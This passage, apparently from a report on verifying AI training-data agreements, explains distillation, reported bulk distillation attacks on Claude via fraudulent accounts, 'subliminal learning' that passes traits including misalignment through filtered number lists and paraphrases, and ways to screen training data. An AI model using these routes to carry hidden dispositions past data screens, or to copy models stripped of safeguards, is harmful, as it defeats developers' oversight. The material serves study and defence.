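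Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body for AI developers, describes it as a cheap way to transfer knowledge and capabilities, with ordinary uses such as making a smaller version of a flagship model. Outsiders usually have only the teacher's text, but within one company the student may also train on the teacher's internal activity or on the probability it gives to every possible next token. Those numbers are training data too, and a log that lists only text files would omit them.

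A student may acquire a fact, such as the 46 parts of feldspar, or a skill, such as adjusting a glaze that runs off the pot. It may also acquire a disposition, or behavioural tendency, such as recommending blue glazes to everyone who asks.

### Facts and skills

When a teacher model states a fact, the output is ordinary text, so the findings on restatements apply to it. The models that O'Neill and colleagues trained could use an invented fact after about two dozen varied examples, and a teacher can write that many in a few minutes. Teachers may already be passing on knowledge this way by accident. Yang and colleagues found reworded HumanEval exercises in CodeAlpaca. GPT-3.5 wrote those exercises and could have learned the originals in its own training.

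The teacher model's memory limits this route. A teacher that has only partly memorised Harbour Blue might write 46 parts of feldspar in most lessons and 44 or 50 in others. A student trained on all of them would probably learn the most common figure, so scattered errors might do little harm. But if the teacher always writes 44, generating more lessons won't correct the error.

Skills are harder to write down, and much of the research on distillation measures how well they transfer. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on the reasoning traces of three commercial models (the working a model writes out before its answer). It then tested the fine-tuned model on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and the harder MATH.

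| What the student trained on | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| Questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

On GSM8K, the easier test, the traces raised the score by about 50 points more than the bare answers did. On MATH they added at most 5 points. Some of the gain on GSM8K may reflect ability that the student already had, because models usually do better when they write out their steps, and the traces gave it examples of this. Summaries of the traces also helped the student, but less than the full traces did.

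To say how much of a teacher's ability a student acquires, researchers often use the share of the gap that training closes:

gap closed = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applied this measure to student models with under a billion parameters that learned to summarize text. The students closed 92% of the gap with their teachers on summary length, but only 12% on faithfulness to the source. A student can evidently copy how a teacher's work looks much sooner than its accuracy, so a model that writes convincing glaze recipes may still get the amount of silica wrong. The measure becomes unstable when the initial gap between teacher and student is small.

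In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), distillation helped student models little on three reasoning tasks, including spotting formal fallacies, where even a much better teacher gave no consistent advantage. A verifier therefore can't infer a student's abilities from its teacher's.

A model can also acquire a skill from another model without any training. In *D-Skill* (2026), an analyst model compares how a teacher and a student handle the same tasks and writes up the difference as instructions, which the student reads each time it works. On spreadsheets, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles, the instructions closed 75% to 95% of the gap between student and teacher. The method transfers only what the analyst can put into words and the student can carry out. Since the student's weights never change, even a perfect training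 log would not contain the instructions, and an agreement that restricts only training would not forbid their use.

### Copying on an industrial scale

In 2026, AI companies reported that competitors were training on their models' outputs in bulk and without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges. The company said the laboratories were targeting Claude's reasoning, tool use and coding abilities. According to an article in Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested its models' outputs.

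The alleged volume then grew. The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story from September, reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, peaking at nearly three million a day. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gave early evidence that new safeguards had cut the data harvested by around 90% to 99%.

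These companies worry about losing safeguards. A student model can learn what its teacher knows about computer security without learning when to refuse, and Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Its example in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* repeats Anthropic's claim that GLM-5.3 drew on American models, and adds that a US government centre judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Z.ai did not immediately reply to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

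All of these figures come from a company with a commercial interest in the matter, and they cover the number of exchanges, not how much the accused laboratories' models gained. The Frontier Model Forum says that gain depends partly on how many outputs a copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training. Limits on bulk copying should therefore protect a skill better than a short fact. A 99% cut in outputs would hamper someone who needs millions of worked examples, but not someone who wants Harbour Blue, which fits in a single reply.

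Anthropic also says it identified the laboratories from its own records of accounts and requests. The teacher model's owner therefore held evidence about where the text came from. A laboratory's own log might have listed every exchange as a file with a valid hash without showing which model wrote it.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

A reader can find a fact in a teacher model's text and can often recognize a skill, but dispositions can be much harder to see. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) described student models that acquired a teacher's preferences from text with no apparent connection to those preferences. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

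In the main experiment, researchers instructed a model to love owls. They had this teacher continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384", and discarded any reply that wasn't purely numbers in the required format. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists and asked it for its favourite animal in many different ways. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a teacher with no favourite. For owls, the rise was 48 percentage points.

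The same thing happened with computer code and worked mathematics instead of the lists. It also happened with misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful answers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the text, but neither method reliably found the traits in the data.

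The effect generally required the teacher and student to start from the same model. Lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, but the researchers think both were probably trained from the same checkpoint. The lists therefore seem to contain patterns specific to one family of weights, which don't affect other models.

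A theorem helps to explain this. Cloud and colleagues proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of training on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. A simplified version takes only a few lines. Let Δ be the small change that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. On some input, let J be the table of derivatives that gives the effect of each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a training step of size η to shrink the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ (Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped). Multiplying this by the teacher's own change shows whether the two point the same way:

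Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η|JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square is never negative, so the student moves partly in the teacher's direction, or does not move if the teacher's change has no effect on the output for that input. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between their outputs is no longer JΔ, and the argument fails.

The theorem covers a single tiny training step. It doesn't predict how far a student moves over a whole training run, or whether any particular trait will become noticeable. The researchers also found the effect in a very simple network, where a student learned to recognize handwritten digits although its training included no pictures of digits and none of the teacher's scores for them.

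Others have since extended the experiments. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed from teacher to student through eight new kinds of task. When the task was summarizing, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never did. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students of a teacher with a favourite colour sometimes shifted towards related colours too. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) took a student whose teacher had a favourite animal and used it as the text-reading part of an image generator, which then drew that animal more often. Preferences for a colour or an artistic style did not carry over.

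### The same effect in faithful paraphrases

Developers often train on web text that a model has rephrased, but rarely on lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a preference can pass through paraphrases that keep the original meaning. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for fidelity and that contained no words linked to the animal. They then fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases from a model given no preference.

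They also tried sentences that insulted the animal, for example by describing dolphins as vicious bullies.

| Teacher's favourite | Rise after unrelated sentences (points) | Rise after insulting sentences (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (could be chance) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect. Owls, the best-known example from the lists of numbers, showed no effect distinguishable from chance. The effect changed little when the text insulted the animal. Training a student model on thousands of unkind sentences about dolphins increased its preference for them if the paraphrasing model preferred dolphins. When a neutral model paraphrased the same insults, the student's preference hardly changed, so frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain the result.

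Gisler and colleagues can't completely rule out slight differences in meaning between the two sets of paraphrases, because no human checked the fidelity scores. They tested only one model and only preferences for animals.

### An artifact of the training method

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a common shortcut in fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes each original matrix of weights M₀ and learns a correction to it:

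M = M₀ + (α/r) B A

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 64,000. Cloud and colleagues used rank 8 for their open-weight models.

Nief and colleagues repeated the number experiment at many ranks, mainly on versions of Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3. They also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. The table shows how often Qwen named the wolf as its favourite animal after training on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. Before this training, Qwen did so 8.9% of the time.

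| Rank | Same system prompt as in training (%) | Empty system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 11.4 |
| 4 | 9.1 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 12.9 |
| 16 | 22.0 | 13.1 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 12.9 |
| 64 | 46.3 | 12.8 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 10.8 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 10.7 |

With matching prompts, the preference rose and then fell as the rank increased, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. Without the system prompt, it barely appeared at any rank. The default prompt introduces the model as Qwen, and when the researchers switched off the learned correction at the word "Qwen" alone, most of the effect disappeared. They suggest that the student ties the teacher's preference to words it saw throughout training. The best rank differed between animals, and dolphins, the strongest case for Gisler and colleagues, showed no effect in Qwen.

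The two groups' results may be compatible. Gisler and colleagues trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose. If the service uses LoRA, their findings fit the explanation by Nief and colleagues, but outsiders can't check whether it does. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* doesn't settle the question, because it also used LoRA. Nief and colleagues studied mostly animal preferences in two open-weight models. Their results don't show that full fine-tuning would stop misalignment from passing between models, and the theorem isn't restricted to LoRA.

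The evidence suggests that a teacher's disposition can pass through text that looks unrelated to it, but whether it does depends on the trait, the shared starting point, the training method and the prompt. Developers who fine-tune a copy of the teacher's own base model have the most reason for concern. A new model that starts from random weights doesn't meet the theorem's condition. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Draganov and colleagues found transfer between different models when the teacher had answered a broad range of questions. But Gisler and colleagues note that in related work by Draganov's team, traces of the trait's meaning had survived the filter, so a careful screen might have caught them.

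Better tools may also make the hidden signal easier to find. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) created a bias by adding a fixed direction to the teacher's internal activity, and found that the weight changes computed from the resulting data correlated with that direction. Amjith and colleagues report a method that identifies nearly every student's trait from its weights alone. Both methods are new and require access to a model's weights.

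### From preferences to recipes

These language-model experiments show that preferences and similar tendencies can transfer, but they do not show that a model can learn technical knowledge from unrelated text. A student that learns to favour owls already knows what an owl is and sometimes named one before training, so a small shift can change its answer. To recite Harbour Blue, the student would need four particular figures that it had no reason to prefer, and a blind guess at all four has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being right. The digit classifier did acquire a skill, but it was a tiny network, and recognizing ten digits is very different from knowing a procedure.

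The theorem doesn't exclude the stronger claim, because it applies to all the teacher's weights, including any that store the amount of feldspar. The claim would still need testing. Researchers could choose several invented recipes at random and teach each to a separate copy of one base model. Each copy would then write text on other subjects, a filter would remove anything about glazes, and a fresh student would train on each filtered set. If a student gave its own teacher's feldspar figure clearly more than one time in 16, and more often than the other teachers' students did, some knowledge would have passed from teacher to student.

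The result would matter to a verifier only if it also held with full fine-tuning, different prompts and a realistic amount of text. The student would need to get all the settings right together, because a tendency towards one correct setting is little use to a potter. Until an experiment like this succeeds, a verifier has much more reason to worry about lessons that state the recipe openly.

### The generating model as a source

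The text a teacher model writes can't carry more of the recipe than the teacher's weights and prompt contain, whether it states the recipe in plain sentences or leaves a trace of it in lists of numbers. The generating model is therefore part of the source material, along with the web pages. A log of a million synthetic lessons accounts for their origin only if it also identifies the model that wrote them and the data that model was trained on. Cloud and colleagues similarly suggest in *Nature* that safety evaluations may need to examine the origins of models and training data. Gisler and colleagues think tracking provenance and testing the generating model directly may work where filtering the text does not.

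The teacher may itself have been taught by another model. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a preference for owls passed down a chain of ten generations and faded only slowly. Each generation was a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 trained on number lists from the previous one, filtered to digits and punctuation. A recipe written in plain words need not fade at all, since every model in the chain can restate all four settings. The verifier therefore has to trace the chain back to models trained from random weights on data that somebody can account for.

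Sometimes a date is enough to rule out a model as the source of a secret. If somebody committed to a model's weights in February and the potter first mixed Harbour Blue in March, the model contains none of the 16 bits, whatever it trained on. This works only for secrets newer than the model.

A model can also be a source of information by selecting training data rather than writing it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes a method from Aden-Ali and colleagues in which a biased teacher model scores existing examples by how well they agree with it, and the developer trains on the highest-scoring ones. The teacher influences the training data through the choice of texts, as the editor did by deleting the wrong guesses about feldspar. Every selected file could match a public dataset, so the record would have to include models that filter and rank data as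 well as those that write it.

If applied strictly, Denning's labels would exclude everything written by any commercial model whose web crawl included the forum page. The pottery firms could use a less strict rule, either registering and testing each model before it writes training data or screening what it writes. Some legal proposals go further and extend penalties to models descended from an unlawfully trained model.

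The third company never signed the pottery firms' agreement and may treat its training data as a trade secret. Even if it is willing to disclose that data, it may not know whether the forum page was in its crawl if it kept no log. The first firm's own web crawl will also contain pages that language models wrote, usually with nothing to identify the model.

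## Screening the content before it is logged

A reviewer can read a lesson on blue glazes even if nobody can establish where it came from. A content screen automates this review, flagging documents that appear to contain controlled knowledge whatever their origin. Screens can match strings, compare embeddings, apply a trained classifier or use a language model as a judge, with each method needing more computation than the one before. Many of the published measurements of how well screens work come from developers who screen training data for benchmark questions, because they have the exact text they want to keep out.

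### Matching strings

A string screen takes a list of forbidden texts and searches for runs of consecutive words or tokens, called n-grams, that also occur in the training data. A common score is

overlap = (runs found in both texts) / (runs in the forbidden text)

The line "46 parts feldspar, 27 parts silica, 18 parts whiting and 9 parts kaolin" has 13 words, so it contains six runs of eight consecutive words. A document that quotes the line scores 100%, regardless of its length. Each of the following edits lowers the score, but a potter could still mix the same glaze. Changing "46" to "46.0" changes only the first run, so the score falls to 83%. Changing "whiting" to "calcium carbonate" changes five runs, so the score falls to 17%. Changing "silica" to "quartz" lowers the score to 0%, because every run includes the sixth word.

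Shorter runs survive more edits, but they also turn up more often by coincidence.

### Comparing embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

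The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A good multilingual embedding model should give the English and German versions of the Harbour Blue page similar vectors.

An embedding model would probably also give a similar vector to a recipe for some other blue glaze. Embeddings reflect subject and style as well as facts, and two recipes that differ only in their quantities are otherwise nearly identical. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a model for computer security, shows how many false alarms this can cause. Exact matching and n-grams found no overlap between one dataset and a benchmark called CM-500. Embedding similarity gave a figure of 33.2, presumably the percentage of benchmark questions with a match, which fell to 2.2 after a language model checked the matches. If the language model was right,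 more than nine in ten of the embedding matches were false.

### Trained classifiers

String and embedding screens compare a document with a forbidden text, while a classifier learns from examples. People or a larger model label documents as controlled or harmless, and a small model learns from these labels to estimate the probability that a document is controlled. The developer then removes each new document whose estimated probability is above a chosen threshold.

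A classifier can flag a recipe that is not on any list, so it suits a rule against a whole subject, such as cobalt glazes. It is less suited to distinguishing Harbour Blue from similar glazes. It may also miss documents that differ from its training examples. For example, if all the labelled recipes came from web forums, it might give a low score to a recipe in a ballad.

### A language model as judge

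A judge receives the document and either a forbidden text or a written description of what the rule forbids, and returns a verdict, often with a reason. A capable model could work out that "twice nine of whiting" in the ballad means 18 parts, then subtract to find the amount of silica. It can also make mistakes, and any instructions in the text may influence its verdict.

Running a large model on every document in a web crawl would be expensive, so developers first use cheaper methods to make a shortlist. Yang and colleagues proposed this approach in 2023. For each test question, their program uses embeddings to retrieve the most similar training items, and a language model then judges each pair. This combination was more accurate than embeddings alone, which flagged many harmless texts.

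### Two developers' screens in 2026

Developers still disagree about how much of this screening is worth doing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of open models whose developers relied on string matching alone. Their program looks for runs of eight tokens from benchmark questions, up from the tool's default of five, extends each match token by token, and gives more weight to rare runs. It requires closer matches for short questions than for long ones. The developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher.

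The developers removed 88,625 documents from 30 datasets, and contamination affected at most 0.026% of the documents in any dataset. About 172,000 of the 197,149 matches scored at least 0.95, which means they were nearly exact copies. The method finds little besides near-exact copies, so these scores don't show that most leaked questions were copies. The developers acknowledge that it will not find paraphrased or translated questions. That is a considerable gap in this corpus, because their own pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, and the public datasets they added include rephrased and translated web pages.

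NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a screen designed to catch reworded questions too. It covered the post-training data, which developers use to refine a model after pretraining, and compared it with 30 benchmarks in four stages:

1. Software reduces each sample to its problem statement and strips out template text that recurs across the dataset.
2. Two cheap signals select candidates. One is the overlap of 8-word and 13-word runs. The other is embedding similarity, which the software computes on short overlapping windows so that a question inside a long text still stands out.
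3. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labels each candidate pair. Copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods count as contamination, while a shared topic or style does not. The judge also rates severity from 0 to 4.
4. The software removes samples with a contaminating label and a severity of at least 3.

The screen removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09% of the total. Some were Chinese translations of problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. A few of these asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. They shared almost no n-grams with the English questions but could still teach a model the answers.

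NVIDIA reports that the judge caught 87.5% of contaminated samples on one test set and 79.1% on another. The researchers made these sets by altering every question in two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks for a computer's command line) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). They applied 13 kinds of alteration at four strengths, producing 4,361 variants of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 9,702 of the GPQA questions. Neither set includes leaks found in real training data, where nobody knows the correct labels. The judge also wrongly flagged one of 12,763 harmless questions added from similar benchmarks.

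On the same tests, n-gram overlap caught about a quarter of the variants. Embedding similarity caught 61.2% and 47.4% at a threshold that flagged no harmless question. The next table shows how much the catch rate depended on the kind of alteration. It counts a variant as caught if any of the three methods matched it to its source, so its rates are slightly higher than those of the judge alone.

| Alteration | Terminal-Bench variants caught (%) | GPQA variants caught (%) |
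|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Placed among other questions | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Paraphrase | 97.2 | 93.2 |
| Translation | 94.7 | 79.4 |
| Cut down to the beginning | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| Restated more generally | 73.6 | 65.0 |
| Words deleted | 67.1 | 55.3 |

The paraphrase figures are encouraging for a verifier, because rewording defeats a string screen. NVIDIA considers the results conservative, since some heavily altered variants no longer identified the original question but still counted as misses. The results may be optimistic in other ways, because the judge can only catch samples that the initial signals have shortlisted, and real leaks may take forms that the researchers didn't simulate. The screen also checks only the problem statement, which makes sense for benchmark questions. A screen for Harbour Blue would have to check the answers as well, because a question such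 as "How do I mix it?" contains none of the recipe.

### What filtered models did not know

Filtering out documents is useful only if the model then fails to learn the knowledge in them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They tried to filter out material on a field of biology that researchers use as a proxy for knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

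The filter had two stages. In the first, a language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main pretraining data, passed without further checks. In the second, a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents could review the rest and return the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

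O'Brien and colleagues tried two versions. The stricter one skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword list caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The other used the classifier in the final stage only, which reduced deletions there to 4.96%.

Multiple-choice tests can exaggerate what a model knows. On the original benchmark for this subject, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a test in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored below the unfiltered model on multiple-choice questions. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

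O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens from the forbidden subject, over 10,000 steps, and the models showed substantial resistance to learning it throughout. Earlier safeguards, which suppress knowledge in a finished model, had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring back the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the earlier safeguards.

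This resistance probably wouldn't extend to a single recipe. To learn a field of biology, a model must learn thousands of facts together. But the models O'Neill and colleagues trained could use an invented fact after about two dozen varied examples. Anyone who fine-tuned a filtered model on a few lessons about Harbour Blue could expect it to recite the proportions. A screen therefore has to cover later training as well as pretraining.

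Filtering also does not stop a model from using information it is given after training. The filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied passages. An agreement meant to keep potters from getting the recipe would therefore also need other controls.

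A more important limitation for laundering is that the experiment used ordinary web text, which nobody had rewritten to conceal its subject. The stricter filter also deleted many harmless documents to achieve its result. Deleting 8.42% of a log of a billion documents would remove 84 million.

### Passages inside harmless documents

Deleting whole documents is wasteful because controlled knowledge often takes up a small part of a harmless text. A potter's memoir might fill 300 pages and give the Harbour Blue recipe in one line. A document screen must either delete the memoir or leave the recipe in. If its score reflects the text as a whole, it may not notice the line at all. (The fragments discussed earlier are a different problem, because no single passage there gives the recipe.)

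Models can learn from such short passages, as Rathi and Radford (2026) point out in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. GPT-2, for example, picked up basic French from the English documents in its training data that happened to quote a sentence or two of French.

Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. As a harmless test case, they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, in models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared two methods, loss masking and removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical words but is not trained to predict them. In removal, the model is not trained to predict them either, and a placeholder replaces them in the text. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may still learn something from the words it reads.

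They measured the effect as a slowdown in computation:

slowdown = (compute used to train the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well)

For the largest model, removing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for deleting documents. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Token filtering also did less damage to biology performance for the same effect on medical performance. It outperformed document filtering at every model size tested, and both methods became more effective as models grew.

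A 7,000-fold slowdown measures how well a model predicts medical writing in general, so it doesn't show whether a particular fact got through the filter. Medicine is also a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary, whereas a token filter for Harbour Blue would have to recognize one line of ordinary pottery terms and numbers. Missing that line once could be enough to let the information through.

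### The arithmetic of rare documents

A screen can have good error rates and still produce an unmanageable list of alarms, because controlled documents are rare. Suppose a log contains one billion documents, of which 10,000 are controlled. The screen has a recall of 87.5%, the better of the two Nemotron figures, and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, as in the earlier example.

| | Controlled documents | Harmless documents |
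|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8,750 | 999,990 |
| Passed | 1,250 | 998,990,010 |

The share of flagged documents that are really controlled, called the precision, is

8,750 / (8,750 + 999,990) ≈ 0.9%

or about one in 115. If a reviewer spent a minute on each flagged document, the work would take about 16,800 hours, which is more than eight years for one full-time employee.

The 1,250 missed documents are even harder to deal with, because they make up only about one in 800,000 of the documents that passed. A verifier who read 10,000 of those at random would probably find none, so random inspection can't measure the screen's recall. The verifier needs test documents with known answers, like NVIDIA's altered questions, mixed in with the real data before screening. As with the 24 ballads, the missed documents would tend to share a form that the screen handles badly. If all 1,250 concerned one glaze,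 they might be enough for a model to learn it.

A second screen can shorten the list. Suppose a judge reviews all the flagged documents, confirms 95% of the controlled ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. About 8,300 controlled documents and 10,000 false alarms remain, and a reviewer could read those in about eight weeks. However, each stage also loses some of what the previous one caught:

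overall recall = r₁ × r₂ = 0.875 × 0.95 ≈ 83%

Here r₁ is the first screen's recall and r₂ is the judge's recall on the documents it receives. The number of missed documents rises from 1,250 to nearly 1,700.

In testing, the judge in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* raised one false alarm in 12,763 harmless texts. At that rate, it would raise only about 78,000 false alarms if it could screen the whole log. But a rate based on a single error is very uncertain, and the harmless texts in that test were other benchmark questions, which may be easier or harder to judge than web pages.

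### Thresholds and human review

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more controlled documents and flags more harmless ones. Rathi and Radford set theirs to maximize the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives both kinds of error equal weight, which is reasonable when researchers want to remove medicine and keep everything else. An agreement with a strict prohibition would usually need a lower threshold, because missing a recipe breaks the rule and deleting a pottery article does not. Rathi and Radford report that lowering the threshold made even low-quality classifiers highly effective, given enough pretraining computation.

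How low the threshold can go depends on what happens to flagged documents. If software deletes them, a million false alarms remove 0.1% of the billion documents, and nobody has to read any. But the deletions may be concentrated in a few kinds of text. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), on the successor to the multilingual model mentioned earlier, reports that checks for benchmark questions removed 17.4% of one multilingual dataset (60,367 of 346,751 examples), mostly through false alarms, and 0.02% of another. A verifier should therefore examine the deletion rate for each source and language as well as the total.

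If a flag could lead to an accusation that the developer broke the agreement, a person should read the document first. The reviewer would need some knowledge of pottery, because a recipe in grams may look different from one in parts even when the proportions by weight are the same. Reviewers could also read a sample of documents that scored just below the threshold, where misses should be more common than in the log as a whole. Human review would not help with traits hidden in lists of numbers.

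### Defining what is controlled

Someone has to specify what each of these screens should catch before it can run. A string screen needs the forbidden text, a classifier needs labelled examples, and a judge needs a description. These materials may themselves contain the knowledge that the agreement protects. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, built their keyword list from a collection of biology documents that researchers must apply to access.

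Hashing the forbidden text does not keep a short secret hidden. The program behind *K2-Horizon* stores its runs of eight tokens as hashes, which makes searching fast. If the second firm supplied the recipe line in this form, anyone with the list could find the recipe by hashing guesses, because the simplified Harbour Blue has only 65,536 possible recipes.

A precise screen can reveal the secret even if nobody sees how it works. If the screen flags 46 parts of feldspar and passes 44, a user could submit all 65,536 recipes and learn the right one from the results. The verifier could run the screen in a secure facility and limit queries. Alternatively, the firms could agree on a broader definition, such as any recipe for a cobalt glaze. This broader screen would reveal almost nothing about Harbour Blue, but it would also flag thousands of recipes that neither firm wanted to prohibit.

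The definition must also settle borderline cases. NVIDIA's judge treats a problem with different numbers as contaminated if the same method solves it. Under a similar rule, a lesson on how to develop a glaze like Harbour Blue might count as controlled even if it gave none of the quantities. If the agreement leaves such cases open, whoever writes the judge's instructions will decide them.

### Data and code validation

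In proposals for verifying agreements, "data and code validation" means checking whether a developer's declared data and code follow the rules. It is the second of the two tasks that Baker and colleagues distinguished. The check is useful only if the declaration is accurate, so the verifier screens the files whose hashes appear in the log. *K2-Horizon* describes the useful practice of logging every line that the screen removes, so that someone else can repeat the screening and compare the results.

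The verifier must check the training code because it determines what the model learns from the files. With loss masking, for example, the logged memoir still contains the Harbour Blue recipe, but a separate instruction prevents the model from training on that line. A verifier who examined only the file would report a violation that had not happened. The verifier must also check that the code follows the instruction, or they could miss a real violation. If a program generates text during training, the verifier must screen that text too, because there is no finished file to read beforehand.

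Both parties also need to get the same result from the same screen, so they would have to fix the judge's version, instructions and threshold in advance. NVIDIA set its judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero. But that judge is a commercial model that Anthropic could withdraw, and then nobody could repeat the check exactly. An open-weight judge would avoid that problem, because each firm could keep a copy and commit to its hash when they sign the agreement.

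## Laws that control information in any wording

Governments had to define forbidden information long before anyone screened training data. Secrecy rules cover the information in a document as well as the document itself. Otherwise, an official could lawfully publish a secret report by rewording it. Rules on research data, training-data disclosure and copyright also cover some derived material, though each uses a different test for which material counts.

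### Restating a state secret

In the United States, most secrecy rules come from an executive order, a president's binding instruction to the government. The order in force is the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009). It defines information as "any knowledge that can be communicated", or documents in any physical form, that the US government owns, produced or controls.

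In an original classification decision, an authorized official decides that information needs protection. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The official also assigns a level (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret) and a date or event for declassification. The agency then marks which portions of the document are classified.

Most people who handle secrets never make such a decision, but they routinely restate them in briefings, summaries and emails. The order calls this derivative classification. The term covers paraphrasing a secret, building it into another text or "generating in new form" what was already classified. Plain copying doesn't count, since it produces nothing new to classify. Writers must identify themselves by name or personal identifier and carry the source's markings forward. If they used several sources, they must also list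 them and apply the longest period of secrecy among them, which resembles the join in Denning's theory.

If the recipe for Harbour Blue were a state secret in a marked file, these rules would also cover the apprentices' lesson, the ballad and the German translation. The recipe would stay classified even if a careless writer left off some of the required markings, because the information keeps the level an official assigned to it. A leak to a web forum wouldn't automatically declassify it either.

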